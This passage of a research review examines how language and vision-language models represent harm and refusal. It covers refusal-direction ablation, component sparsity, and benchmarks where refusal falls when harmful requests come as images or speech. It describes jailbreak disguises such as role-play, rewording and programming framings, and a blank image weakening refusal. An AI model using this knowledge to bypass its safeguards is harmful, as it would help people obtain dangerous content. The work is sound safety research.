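*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) follows the harm signal through the layers at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of harmful prompts had almost no similarity with the harm direction up to about layer 8. The similarity then rose steadily through the middle layers and exceeded roughly 0.4 in the late ones. Harmless prompts stayed near zero on average. Models from the Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that information about harm arrives at the last token in the middle of the network. However, the researchers learned a separate direction for each layer, so the results show where they could detect harm but not which layer computed that information.

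In a transformer, only attention can move information from one token to another, so the second step of the account follows from the architecture. The remaining task is to find which attention heads are involved. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights for choosing and transforming information from earlier tokens.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces the refusal direction backwards through these heads. Once a head has chosen which tokens to draw on, it applies a fixed matrix $\mathbf{W}$ to their vectors. The contribution of an input $\mathbf{x}$ to the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ is then

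$$\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf{T}}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{r})^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{r}$ is therefore the input pattern that the head would turn into refusal. For example, if a head maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_2, x_1)$ and refusal lies along (1,0), the head contributes $2x_2$ to refusal, so the pattern to look for in its input is (0,2). Adding up these patterns over all heads in a layer gives a direction to look for one layer earlier, and researchers can repeat the calculation from there. This method gives only the potential contribution of each head, because the head may not attend to the tokens that contain the pattern. It also leaves out the MLPs.

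Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads, so Bosco and Srinivasan looked for the harm signal in the steps that update its running summary of the text. They matched harmful and harmless prompts for wording and structure, so a probe given only surface features scored 0.54, close to chance. A probe on the quantity that sets how much each token adds to the summary scored 0.95, and one on the block's output scored 0.99. They concluded that the quantity setting each token's contribution can be used to detect harm but doesn't control refusal.

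### A narrow channel at the decision token

The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but its activations at the decision token vary in only a few. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal component. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If a single component has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1.

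At the decision token, the ratio was 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B and 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B. At tokens within the text, it was above 33 in the three models with reported values. One likely reason for the difference is that the decision token is the same marker in every prompt, so any differences between prompts there come from attention.

Because the channel is narrow, comparisons at this token are unreliable without a baseline. In OLMo-3, a random direction within the channel would have about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace, and a researcher who expected a value near zero could mistake this for a real connection. Comparing a typed request with an image at the decision token also requires a baseline, since both inputs end with the same marker.

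OLMo-3's developers published checkpoints from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could see when the refusal direction appeared. The pretrained model already had a weak precursor, computed from the same contrast between prompts. Its cosine similarity with the finished chat model's refusal direction was 0.155, compared with up to about 0.07 for random directions with similar variance. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints examined, so the precursor was not gradually turning into the later direction.

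Directions for moral content changed much less. They had formed by the end of pretraining and kept a similarity of about 0.76 through the later training. Safety training therefore seems to have created most of the refusal direction, building on knowledge the model already had. If this holds in other models, a picture could activate a model's knowledge about harm from pretraining without activating its refusal mechanism, which developers built with typed examples.

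### Is the mechanism sparse or distributed?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a direction stops refusal, but they did not show which parts of the network produce that direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in four open models in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. In each model, they chose the layer where ablating the refusal direction was most effective and treated every earlier attention layer and MLP as a separate component. They removed the direction from each component's output before that output joined the residual stream, rather than from the stream itself.

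They started by intervening on all the components, then dropped them one at a time as long as the effect stayed nearly the same. The table shows the components that remained. The effect is the share of 512 held-out harmful requests that received harmful answers, relative to ordinary ablation of the residual stream.

| Model | Attention layers kept | MLPs kept | Share of earlier components | Effect retained |
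|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% |

Intervening on 28% to 48% of the components was enough for 88% to 101% of the effect. Siu and colleagues also tried removing the direction from only the components they had dropped. This had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi, with success rates of 1.6% and 3.3%. The rates were higher in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%), which suggests that these models have more backup components. The method shows that intervening on the selected components is enough to stop most refusals, but not that those components could produce refusal on their own or that no smaller set would be enough.

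Most of the selected components are MLPs, but attention did more to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For each component $c$, the researchers took the difference $\mathbf{r}_c$ between its average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, and computed its share of the refusal direction:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\mathbf{r}_c \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}.$$

In all four models, the largest contributions to the refusal direction came from attention layers. On harmless prompts, these layers tended to add nothing along that direction or to push against it. The MLPs made smaller contributions, spread over more layers, and two of Qwen's MLPs pushed against refusal. Together, the selected components accounted for 50% to 63% of the direction. The rest came from many contributions too small to be selected.

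Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 look much less sparse. The study scored heads by how specifically they contribute to refusal at the decision token. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs also supplied 38% of what the model wrote at that position. None of the ten strongest heads simply copied a harm signal.

These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Siu and colleagues counted whole attention layers, and two layers with 32 heads each contain 64 heads. They also measured how many components they had to edit to stop refusal, while Reblitz-Richardson measured how many heads contribute to it. If several heads write the same signal, many heads can contribute to refusal even though editing a few components stops it.

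Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, use "sparse" in yet another sense. They selected the MLP output channels most relevant to refusal and trained only the weights behind them, typically less than 5% of the model's parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised refusal of crime-related requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, and the model refused 2.6% of harmless requests. Training all the MLP output weights led to a similar refusal rate for harmful requests (86.0%), but the model also refused 15.4% of harmless ones. In Gemma-3-4B, the two methods led to almost the same refusal rate for harmless requests.

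The channels that Kasliwal and colleagues identified were concentrated in the early and final layers, whereas most of the components that Siu and colleagues selected were in the middle. Differences in how the two studies took their measurements may explain this. Kasliwal and colleagues gave the model requests followed by the opening words of a refusal or an answer, and measured its prediction after those words, so some of their channels may help to continue a refusal that has already begun. Siu and colleagues measured activity before the first word of the response, and did not examine any layers after the one they had chosen.

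Many parts of the model contribute to refusal, although editing a limited part can change it. Some studies search at a finer scale for individual safety neurons, including in vision-language models. If one attention head or neuron stayed inactive when the model was given an image, that would be weak evidence about whether the mechanism as a whole had responded.

### Harm, moral judgment and lack of knowledge

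A model might refuse because it detects harm or because it draws on a wider sense of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested these possibilities in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which moral judgments differ. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request into the other and measured the change along the refusal and moral judgment directions at the decision token.

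The patches covered more and more of the moral subspace, a set of directions computed from stories and ethical scenarios. For each size $k$, the study reports

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change when patching } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change when patching everything}}.$$

| Moral directions patched | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
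| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgment kept changing as the patch grew, but the change in refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect. Patching only a harm direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm but not to most other moral content. The harm direction leaves about two thirds of the effect unexplained, so harm alone can't account for refusal.

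The evidence has other limits. The 95% interval for the study's overall contrast between judgment and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39), although the plateau for refusal appeared again in a second set of pairs. Because OLMo-3 rarely refuses (about 17% of the most severe requests in one test), the experiment measured movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals.

The study ran its full causal test on only this one model, and a shorter version in Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Patching Llama's moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while patching the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, but the same ablation hardly affected OLMo-3's moral judgments. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on broader moral content.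 The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive, and the study has only correlations for GPT-OSS-20B.

The models also differ in how early the decision to refuse becomes fixed. In Llama's earlier layers, patching in harmless content reliably reduced the refusal signal. At layer 16 it did not, although patching in harmful content increased the signal, so the decision seems hard to undo by that point. GPT-OSS-20B's decision can change much later, during reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that argued for refusal, the model refused all seven of the harmless requests tested. The signal at the decision token therefore reflects a choice already made in earlier layers in some models, but that choice can still change in others.

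Models can also refuse because they lack knowledge. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt was about something the model couldn't know, such as a fictional person, and another was an unsafe request. The other two were similar, but the model should answer them. They tested three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

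Son and colleagues computed one direction for knowledge refusals, where the model lacks the answer, and one for safety refusals, each as the average difference between refused prompts and their answerable counterparts. The two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Later layers added more specific information, about uncertainty for knowledge refusals and policy for safety refusals. They describe this as committing to refusal first and specifying the reason afterwards.

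The shared direction makes any test with images harder to interpret. A model that declines to describe a photograph because it is too blurred may activate much the same direction as when it declines a dangerous request. Activity along the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that the model recognised harm, so researchers need to measure the harm signal separately.

### Training harm and refusal to activate together

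If harm and refusal are separate signals, a model can represent harm without refusing. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of disguised request. Role-play suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, and rewording did the opposite. Disguising requests as programming tasks suppressed both, and the model's activations resembled those for harmless prompts.

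The harm signal often came back while the model was writing its answer, after it had already begun to comply. Over the first 32 tokens of the response, activations for the role-play and reworded requests resembled those for openly harmful answers. The signal was weaker for the programming tasks.

Chua and colleagues also found that the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separated in the later layers. They therefore trained the model to activate both on harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity with the harm direction at the last instruction token, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity with the refusal direction just before the answer. For a harmful request, the loss is

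$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is a target value. With $m = 0.5$, a request with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 for harm and 0.4 for refusal, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity with either direction. A matching loss applies during the response. Two further terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

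The table compares results for Llama with those of other training methods. The figures for harmful answers are averages over four kinds of disguised request. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal.

| Training | Harmful answers | XSTest | CoCoNot | Average capability score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Supervised refusal examples | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
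| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 64.5 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |

HARC reduced harmful answers almost as much as DPO, with far less over-refusal than DPO. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 63.2% to 13.3%, and over-refusal also fell. This supports the idea that a missing link between harm and refusal causes some failures. But the comparison with supervised training doesn't isolate the effect of that link, because HARC also includes the term that preserves harmless answers. The harm direction is also uncertain because it comes from the last instruction token, and the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets. Chang and colleagues' check for sentence endings is therefore relevant here too.

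The model improved least on requests disguised as programming tasks, where harmful answers fell from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues say that the method can only strengthen a signal that already exists, and that training has almost no gradient to work with when an activation is perpendicular to both directions. The gradient explanation is doubtful, because for a cosine similarity $p$ and an activation $\mathbf{h}$, the size of the gradient is $\sqrt{1-p^2}/\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$, which is largest in the perpendicular case, $p = 0$. A more likely reason is that the training set contained few or no such requests, so the model went on treating them as harmless. The researchers suggest including them when computing the directions.

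They leave multimodal models to future work. This kind of training might help a model that represents a harmful picture as harmful but doesn't refuse, but if the model represents the picture as harmless, strengthening the existing signals on typed requests probably won't help.

### The steps from input to refusal

For a model to refuse an input because it is harmful, several things have to happen:

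1. The model has to represent the content as harmful. Recognising the objects in a picture may not be enough if the harm depends on how they combine with each other or with the typed question.
2. That information has to reach the positions where refusal forms. In a transformer, some attention heads must draw on the tokens that contain it. With an image, these may be image positions or text positions that have already absorbed information from the image.
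3. Attention layers and MLPs have to turn the information into activity along a refusal direction. Safety training builds most of this step, so it may fail on inputs unlike the training examples even when the model has recognised the harm.
4. The refusal signal has to be strong enough to change the first words of the answer. In a reasoning model, it also has to last through the reasoning.

Steering along the refusal direction bypasses the first three steps, so if it makes the model refuse a harmful picture, that shows only that the last step works. Steering along the harm direction at the request's tokens bypasses the first step and tests the other three. If the model refuses with this steering but not without it, the model probably did not represent the picture as harmful, or did so too weakly.

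## How much less do models refuse when a request arrives as an image or speech?

Moving a request from typed text to another input channel lowers refusal by more than 80 percentage points in some models, makes almost no difference in others, and occasionally raises refusal. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from whether the typed question still states the harm. When it does, adding a picture changes little in most recent models, but refusal usually falls when only the picture or sound conveys the harm.

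### Text refusal after vision training

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared image and text inputs in three adapted models. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had another model caption each one. The adapted models then received either an image or its caption, with an instruction to describe the toxic content. The researchers also gave the captions to each adapted model's underlying language model, as it was before vision training.

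They measured how often a model avoided giving a toxic response, using Llama 2 7B as the judge. A harmless description would also count as a success, so this is not exactly a refusal rate. The table shows the results for guns.

| Adapted model | Caption, before vision training | Caption, after vision training | Image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.46% | 51.94% | 1.95% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.45% | 39.27% | 0.75% |
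| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.42% | 86.90% | 5.72% |

The other six kinds of content showed the same pattern. Vision training changed each result for captions by less than 3 points, and every result for images was 5.72% or lower.

Vision training could make a model refuse fewer images by damaging the backbone's weights, so that the refusal mechanism no longer works properly. Alternatively, the mechanism could remain intact but images could fail to trigger it. Damage should also reduce refusal of text, but in Qwen-VL-Chat, vision training raised the result for gun captions by 0.48 points, while replacing the captions with images lowered it by 81.18 points. Damage therefore explains very little of the gap in these three models.

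These results are limited evidence about dangerous requests, because describing a photograph of a gun is often harmless. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 83.25% on captions about alcohol, which looks more like over-refusal than good judgment. The experiment shows that the models treat the same content differently in the two channels, but not that adding a picture to a dangerous request would make them explain how to carry it out.

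Even a blank image can weaken refusal. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a blank image to harmful typed requests raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful compliance by 28.13% on HADES, a set of harmful requests with images. Some effect of the image input itself must be responsible. The model and the typed request were the same with and without the image, which rules out damaged weights and rewording as causes, and a blank image has no content to misread.

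### The same request with and without an image

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in newer models, including two closed ones, using 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. This benchmark provides each request both as text alone and as text with an image.

| Model | Text only | Text and image | Drop in points | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 99% |
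| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 32% |

The refusal rate fell by an average of 31.61 points in the four open models. It fell by about 26 points in both LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-5.4-mini, but that was most of LLaVA-NeXT's refusals and less than a third of GPT-5.4-mini's.

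A model might refuse the image version of a request less often simply because the harm is less clear in that version. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each request had the same intent, and the models judged that they did for 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs. These judges are also the two closed models in the main test, but their agreement suggests that both can work out what the image versions mean. It's weaker evidence that the versions are equally clear, because a judge comparing them can use the typed version as a guide, while a model that receives only the image version has to notice the harm without that help.

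For the second check, GPT-5.4-mini classified the answers that the open models gave when they didn't refuse the image version. Off-topic answers made up 16.10% for LLaVA-1.5 and between 1.16% and 6.25% for the other three, so misread pictures seem to explain only a small part of the drop in refusals. But not every on-topic answer was a full one. Of LLaVA-NeXT's classified answers, 25.00% addressed the harmful request and 68.75% addressed it only partly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models still engage with the harmful intent when they fail to refuse.

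### Varying the picture and the question separately

The VISAFE-EVAL benchmark, introduced in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, separates the effect of the picture from that of the typed question. It starts from 472 harmful requests and uses three kinds of question for each:

- the harmful request itself
- an unrelated harmless question
- a neutral question that asks for the steps of whatever activity the image shows.

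Each question appears under eight conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and harmful text written in the image in three different styles. This gives 472 × 3 × 8 = 11,328 inputs per model. The researchers tested ten models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

The table gives averages over the ten models for the main combinations.

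| Typed question | Image | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | None | 92.6% | 79.2–99.6% |
| Harmful | Blank | 92.5% | 71.8–98.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful picture | 90.9% | 67.8–99.5% |
| Neutral | Harmful text | 87.5% | 61.7–100.0% |
| Neutral | Harmful picture | 65.3% | 10.4–93.4% |
| Unrelated and harmless | None | 2.6% | 0.9–6.1% |
| Unrelated and harmless | Harmful picture | 18.0% | 3.5–41.6% |
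| Unrelated and harmless | Harmful text | 29.2% | 10.6–59.9% |

When the typed question was harmful, the image made little difference to refusal on average. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of these requests in every image condition. A blank image changed the refusal rate by less than 4 percentage points in seven models, so the large effect in LLaVA-1.5 is not typical of this newer group.

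Adding an image did change how often some models refused. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful typed requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half the cases where it switched to answering, it referred to the image before complying. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate also fell with a harmful picture, from 79.2% to 67.8%. Qwen3-VL-2B's rate rose from 85.6% without an image to between 88% and 99% with one, even when the image was blank. It also refused 41.6% of unrelated harmless questions that came with a harmful picture, the highest rate among the ten models.

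Refusal fell much further when the typed question was neutral and only the picture was harmful. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4% of these inputs, while Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4%. The version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering refused 50.8%, although the two versions refused harmful typed requests at almost the same rate. An average over models hides these differences, and a high refusal rate for text doesn't predict the rate for pictures.

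Harmful text written in the image led to refusal 87.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a harmful picture. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on how much harmful wording the model can read from the image. But pictures are also less precise than words, so some of the difference may arise because a picture leaves it unclear which activity the question is about.

Adding a harmful picture to an unrelated, harmless question raised the average refusal rate from 2.6% to 18.0%. Pictures can therefore contribute to refusal in these models, but much less reliably than harmful words do.

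### Why the image studies disagree

Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both of the 2026 comparisons, so it helps to show how much the test design matters.

| Benchmark | Location of the harm | Typed request only | With image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VISAFE-EVAL | Typed question and picture | 90.7% | 76.9% | 13.8 |
| VISAFE-EVAL | Text written in the image | 90.7% | 78.8% | 11.9 |
| VISAFE-EVAL | Picture only | 90.7% | 62.1% | 28.6 |
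| MM-SafetyBench | Mostly the image | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |

The image versions in MM-SafetyBench usually refer to the image for the harmful part of the request. Refusal drops there by about as much as it does in VISAFE-EVAL when only the picture is harmful, and by more than twice as much as it does in VISAFE-EVAL when the typed question remains harmful. Comparing cases where the harm is in the same place removes most of the apparent conflict between the two studies on this model.

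Wei and colleagues call an input explicitly harmful if its text states the harm, and implicitly harmful if only the image shows it. They argue that results from implicitly harmful inputs are hard to interpret because researchers have to change the wording as well as add an image, so the new wording alone might explain a lost refusal. Fraud and privacy violations are also often harder to recognise in an image than a bomb is.

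Tests with explicitly harmful inputs avoid these problems but are narrower. The words alone can trigger refusal, so these tests show whether an image weakens refusal but not whether a harmful image can cause it. A system that accepts photographs needs both kinds of test, because users can put the important part of a request in either the text or the image.

The location of the harm doesn't fully explain why models refuse less. The blank image weakened refusal in LLaVA-1.5 even though the typed request was unchanged. Wei and colleagues also found that this model complied more often as the picture showed more harmful detail, although the text already stated the harm. LLaVA-1.5 refused fewer than half of the harmful typed requests in MM-SafetyBench, so its refusals may have been easier to disrupt.

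VISAFE-EVAL uses requests that models consistently refused as text. These are probably the most obviously harmful ones, so the 90% refusal rates apply to clear cases. An image might have a larger effect on a borderline request.

### Counting only what the model understood

A model that doesn't understand an image can't knowingly refuse it. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, therefore calculate a conditional refusal rate:

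$$\text{C-RR} = \frac{\text{inputs understood and refused}}{\text{inputs understood}}.$$

To test understanding, they ask the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceives. Five judge models compare its description with the original request and decide by majority vote whether it understood. If a model understands 80 of 100 inputs and refuses 40 of those, its conditional refusal rate is 50%, because the other 20 are excluded.

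The benchmark converts 972 harmful requests into 24 forms. The table shows four of these forms for MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and audio.

| Input | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 66.52% | 15.62% |
| Text and an image of written words | 28.29% | 62.32% |
| Text and speech | 38.71% | 49.75% |
| Text, image and speech | 18.02% | 61.30% |

Among inputs the model understood, refusal fell by 38 points with images and 28 with speech. This supports the conclusion from the intent checks that misunderstanding explains only part of the gap. It also shows that writing harmful words in an image doesn't guarantee refusal. Most models in VISAFE-EVAL refused such images at high rates, but MiniCPM-o-2.6 did not.

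Fewer refusals don't always lead to an equal rise in harmful answers, because a model that doesn't refuse can still give a safe or evasive reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 72.38% of inputs that used one channel and 55.76% of those that paired text with one other channel, but its rate of harmful answers rose only from 7.25% to 9.34%. For Gemini 3 Flash, refusals fell from 77.64% to 46.29% and harmful answers rose from 3.87% to 20.53%. The single-channel figures average over text, images, video and audio, so neither comparison has a text-only baseline.

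### When the same words are spoken

Speech allows a cleaner comparison than images, because a recording can contain exactly the same words as the typed request. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in English and Chinese, using synthetic voices and discarding any clip in which speech recognition got more than 5% of the words wrong. The table shows how often five of the models refused openly harmful requests or redirected the user to safe help.

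| Model | English, typed | English, spoken | Chinese, typed | Chinese, spoken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 90.5% | 93.5% |

None of these models lost 2 points or more when the request was clearly spoken, and Gemini-3-Pro gained 9.6 in English. Varied voices and background sounds had small effects in most cases. The largest drop from typed text was 4.4 points, for Gemini-3-Flash in Chinese. Six of the seven model versions that accept both text and speech refused more of the disguised English requests when they were spoken. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' tendency to give longer, more detailed answers to text.

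This seems to contradict the 28-point drop in MiniCPM-o-2.6, but the studies used different models and different inputs. In VoxSafeBench, the recording contains the whole request. Pan and colleagues put the harmful phrase in the recording and the rest of the instruction in text, so the request becomes harmful only when the model combines the two. This difference explained much of the disagreement about images and probably matters here too, but neither study tested both arrangements on the same speech model.

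Wang and colleagues also asked the models to repeat, format, check or save private details such as card numbers and passwords, using the same words in text and speech. Gemini-3-Pro refused 75.9% of these requests in text, 21.1% in clear speech and 16.2% in speech with varied voices and backgrounds. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 31.5% in text to 1.8% in clear speech. The open models refused slightly more often in speech than in text. A single refusal rate for speech would hide that Gemini-3-Pro was stricter with openly harmful requests when they were spoken, but much less strict with spoken credentials.

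Evidence from older audio models is mixed. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi4 gave more toxic replies to speech and Qwen2 gave more to text, though both differences were small. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-Audio on harmful spoken requests, each paired with a harmless request in similar words. The model refused 62.00% of the harmful requests and 21.60% of the harmless. These figures don't include a typed baseline, but they show that a speech model can fail to refuse many harmful requests while also refusing harmless ones.

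Speech also conveys information that a transcript leaves out. A child might ask how to use a power drill, a question that would be harmless from an adult. In this part of VoxSafeBench, a safe response had to mention the child and then either give a warning or decline to answer. Gemini-3-Pro did this for 39.5% of requests in a child's voice, and for 85.0% when the prompt stated in words that the speaker was a child. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, the rate rose from 18.5% to 58.0%. The models did poorly with voices even though the prompt had reminded them to consider the speaker and background sounds.

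Synthetic audio doesn't seem to be the main reason. When three adults recorded the scripts for several related tests, including one with a child audible in the background, average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. The researchers did not use real recordings to repeat the test in which a child asks the question, so the size of that gap is less certain.

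## Do models miss the harm in an image, or recognise it and fail to refuse?

A model that refuses a typed request but answers its image version might not have represented the image version as harmful, or it might have represented the harm and still not refused. Wei and colleagues call the first explanation the safety perception failure hypothesis. They argue for the second, which they call the recognize-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis. Evidence supports both, partly because researchers on each side have mostly tested different kinds of input.

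With typed requests, models sometimes miss the harm and sometimes recognise it but fail to refuse. Chua and colleagues found both failures with role-play and rewording. Images could also cause either failure, depending on the request.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model's activation has one coordinate for harm and one for refusal, and the model refuses when the refusal coordinate is above 2. A typed request produces (4,3), so the model refuses it. If the image version produces (1,0), the model has missed the harm. If it produces (4,0), the model has recognised the harm and failed to refuse. The model answers in both cases, so we can't tell from its behaviour which one happened.

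Many internal measurements can't distinguish these two cases either. If harmless requests average (0,0) and refused harmful requests average (4,3), the difference gives a unit direction of (0.8,0.6). Along this direction, the typed request has a projection of 5, the missed harm 0.8 and the recognised harm 3.2. A request at (1,4) has the same projection as the recognised harm, but the model would refuse it. Several of the studies in this dispute rely on a direction of this kind, which mixes the two signals.

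### The layers where "sorry" appears

In the three adapted models that Xu and colleagues tested, safe responses were rare for harmful pictures and much more common for captions of the same pictures. To find out why, the researchers looked for the layers where refusal of a caption begins. Xu and colleagues converted the vector at every layer $j$ into word probabilities, not just the last one, and measured how much the probability of each word $x$ had changed since the layer before:

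$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}.$$

They then took the first layer at which the probability of a word like "sorry" or "apologize" rose by a larger factor than that of any other word in the vocabulary. A word's score is the natural log of this factor, so if the probability of "sorry" goes from 0.1% to 5% between two layers, its score is log 50, or about 3.9.

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the toxic words in each caption, and the last token's attention to these words peaked in the same layers. When they blocked that attention in five layers at a time, safe responses fell most for the layers they had identified. This is causal evidence that the models draw on harmful words at a particular depth. However, the prompt included an instruction to reply "Sorry but I cannot" to toxic input, so these layers might be where the models follow that instruction, as well as where trained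 refusal begins.

Next, Xu and colleagues compared the average activation over an image's tokens with the average over its caption's tokens. In the layers they had identified, the cosine similarity between the two was well below what CLIP, a separate image-text model, gave for the same pairs. They concluded that these layers can't extract meaning from images as they do from text. The comparison with CLIP only weakly supports this, because similarities from two networks aren't on the same scale.

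Their last experiment is more informative. They added the caption's average activation $\overline{\mathbf{T}}_j$ to the activation at every image position $k$:

$$\mathbf{I}_j^{k} \leftarrow \mathbf{I}_j^{k} + \overline{\mathbf{T}}_j.$$

Safe responses to harmful pictures rose substantially, and the increase was largest when the researchers made this change in the layers they had identified. The later layers can therefore still produce refusals when the image positions hold the right information, as the missed-harm hypothesis predicts.

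However, the intervention also gives the model the harmful content as text. If the model had already recognised a gun in the picture but failed to refuse, receiving "gun" again in this more familiar form might still have triggered a refusal. Adding only the harm component of the caption, or the caption of a harmless picture, would help to distinguish missing the harm from recognising it and failing to refuse.

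### Does an image make a request look safer?

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tested whether the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B show that a request is harmful. They paired each request that had an image with a text version in which a caption replaced the image. They then trained probes on the last token's activations to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

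| Probe trained on | Tested on | Approximate accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---:|
| Text | Text | 90% |
| Image and text | Image and text | 65% |
| Text | Image and text | 60% |

The probe trained on text classified about 95% of the safe image requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Zou and colleagues concluded that images shift activations towards the "safe" side, so the model overestimates how safe a request is.

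The 65% result is stronger evidence than the 60% result that models miss the harm. A probe trained on text could fail because image inputs occupy a different region, even if harmful and harmless requests are still far apart there. The probe behind the 65% result was trained on image requests, so it could have learned to separate them in that region, but it still did little better than guessing.

Even so, the probe was linear and read only one position, so it could have missed information about the harm that was at the image tokens or encoded nonlinearly. The captions may also have made the text versions too easy, because the captioning model received each request before describing the picture and could include exactly the detail that made the request harmful.

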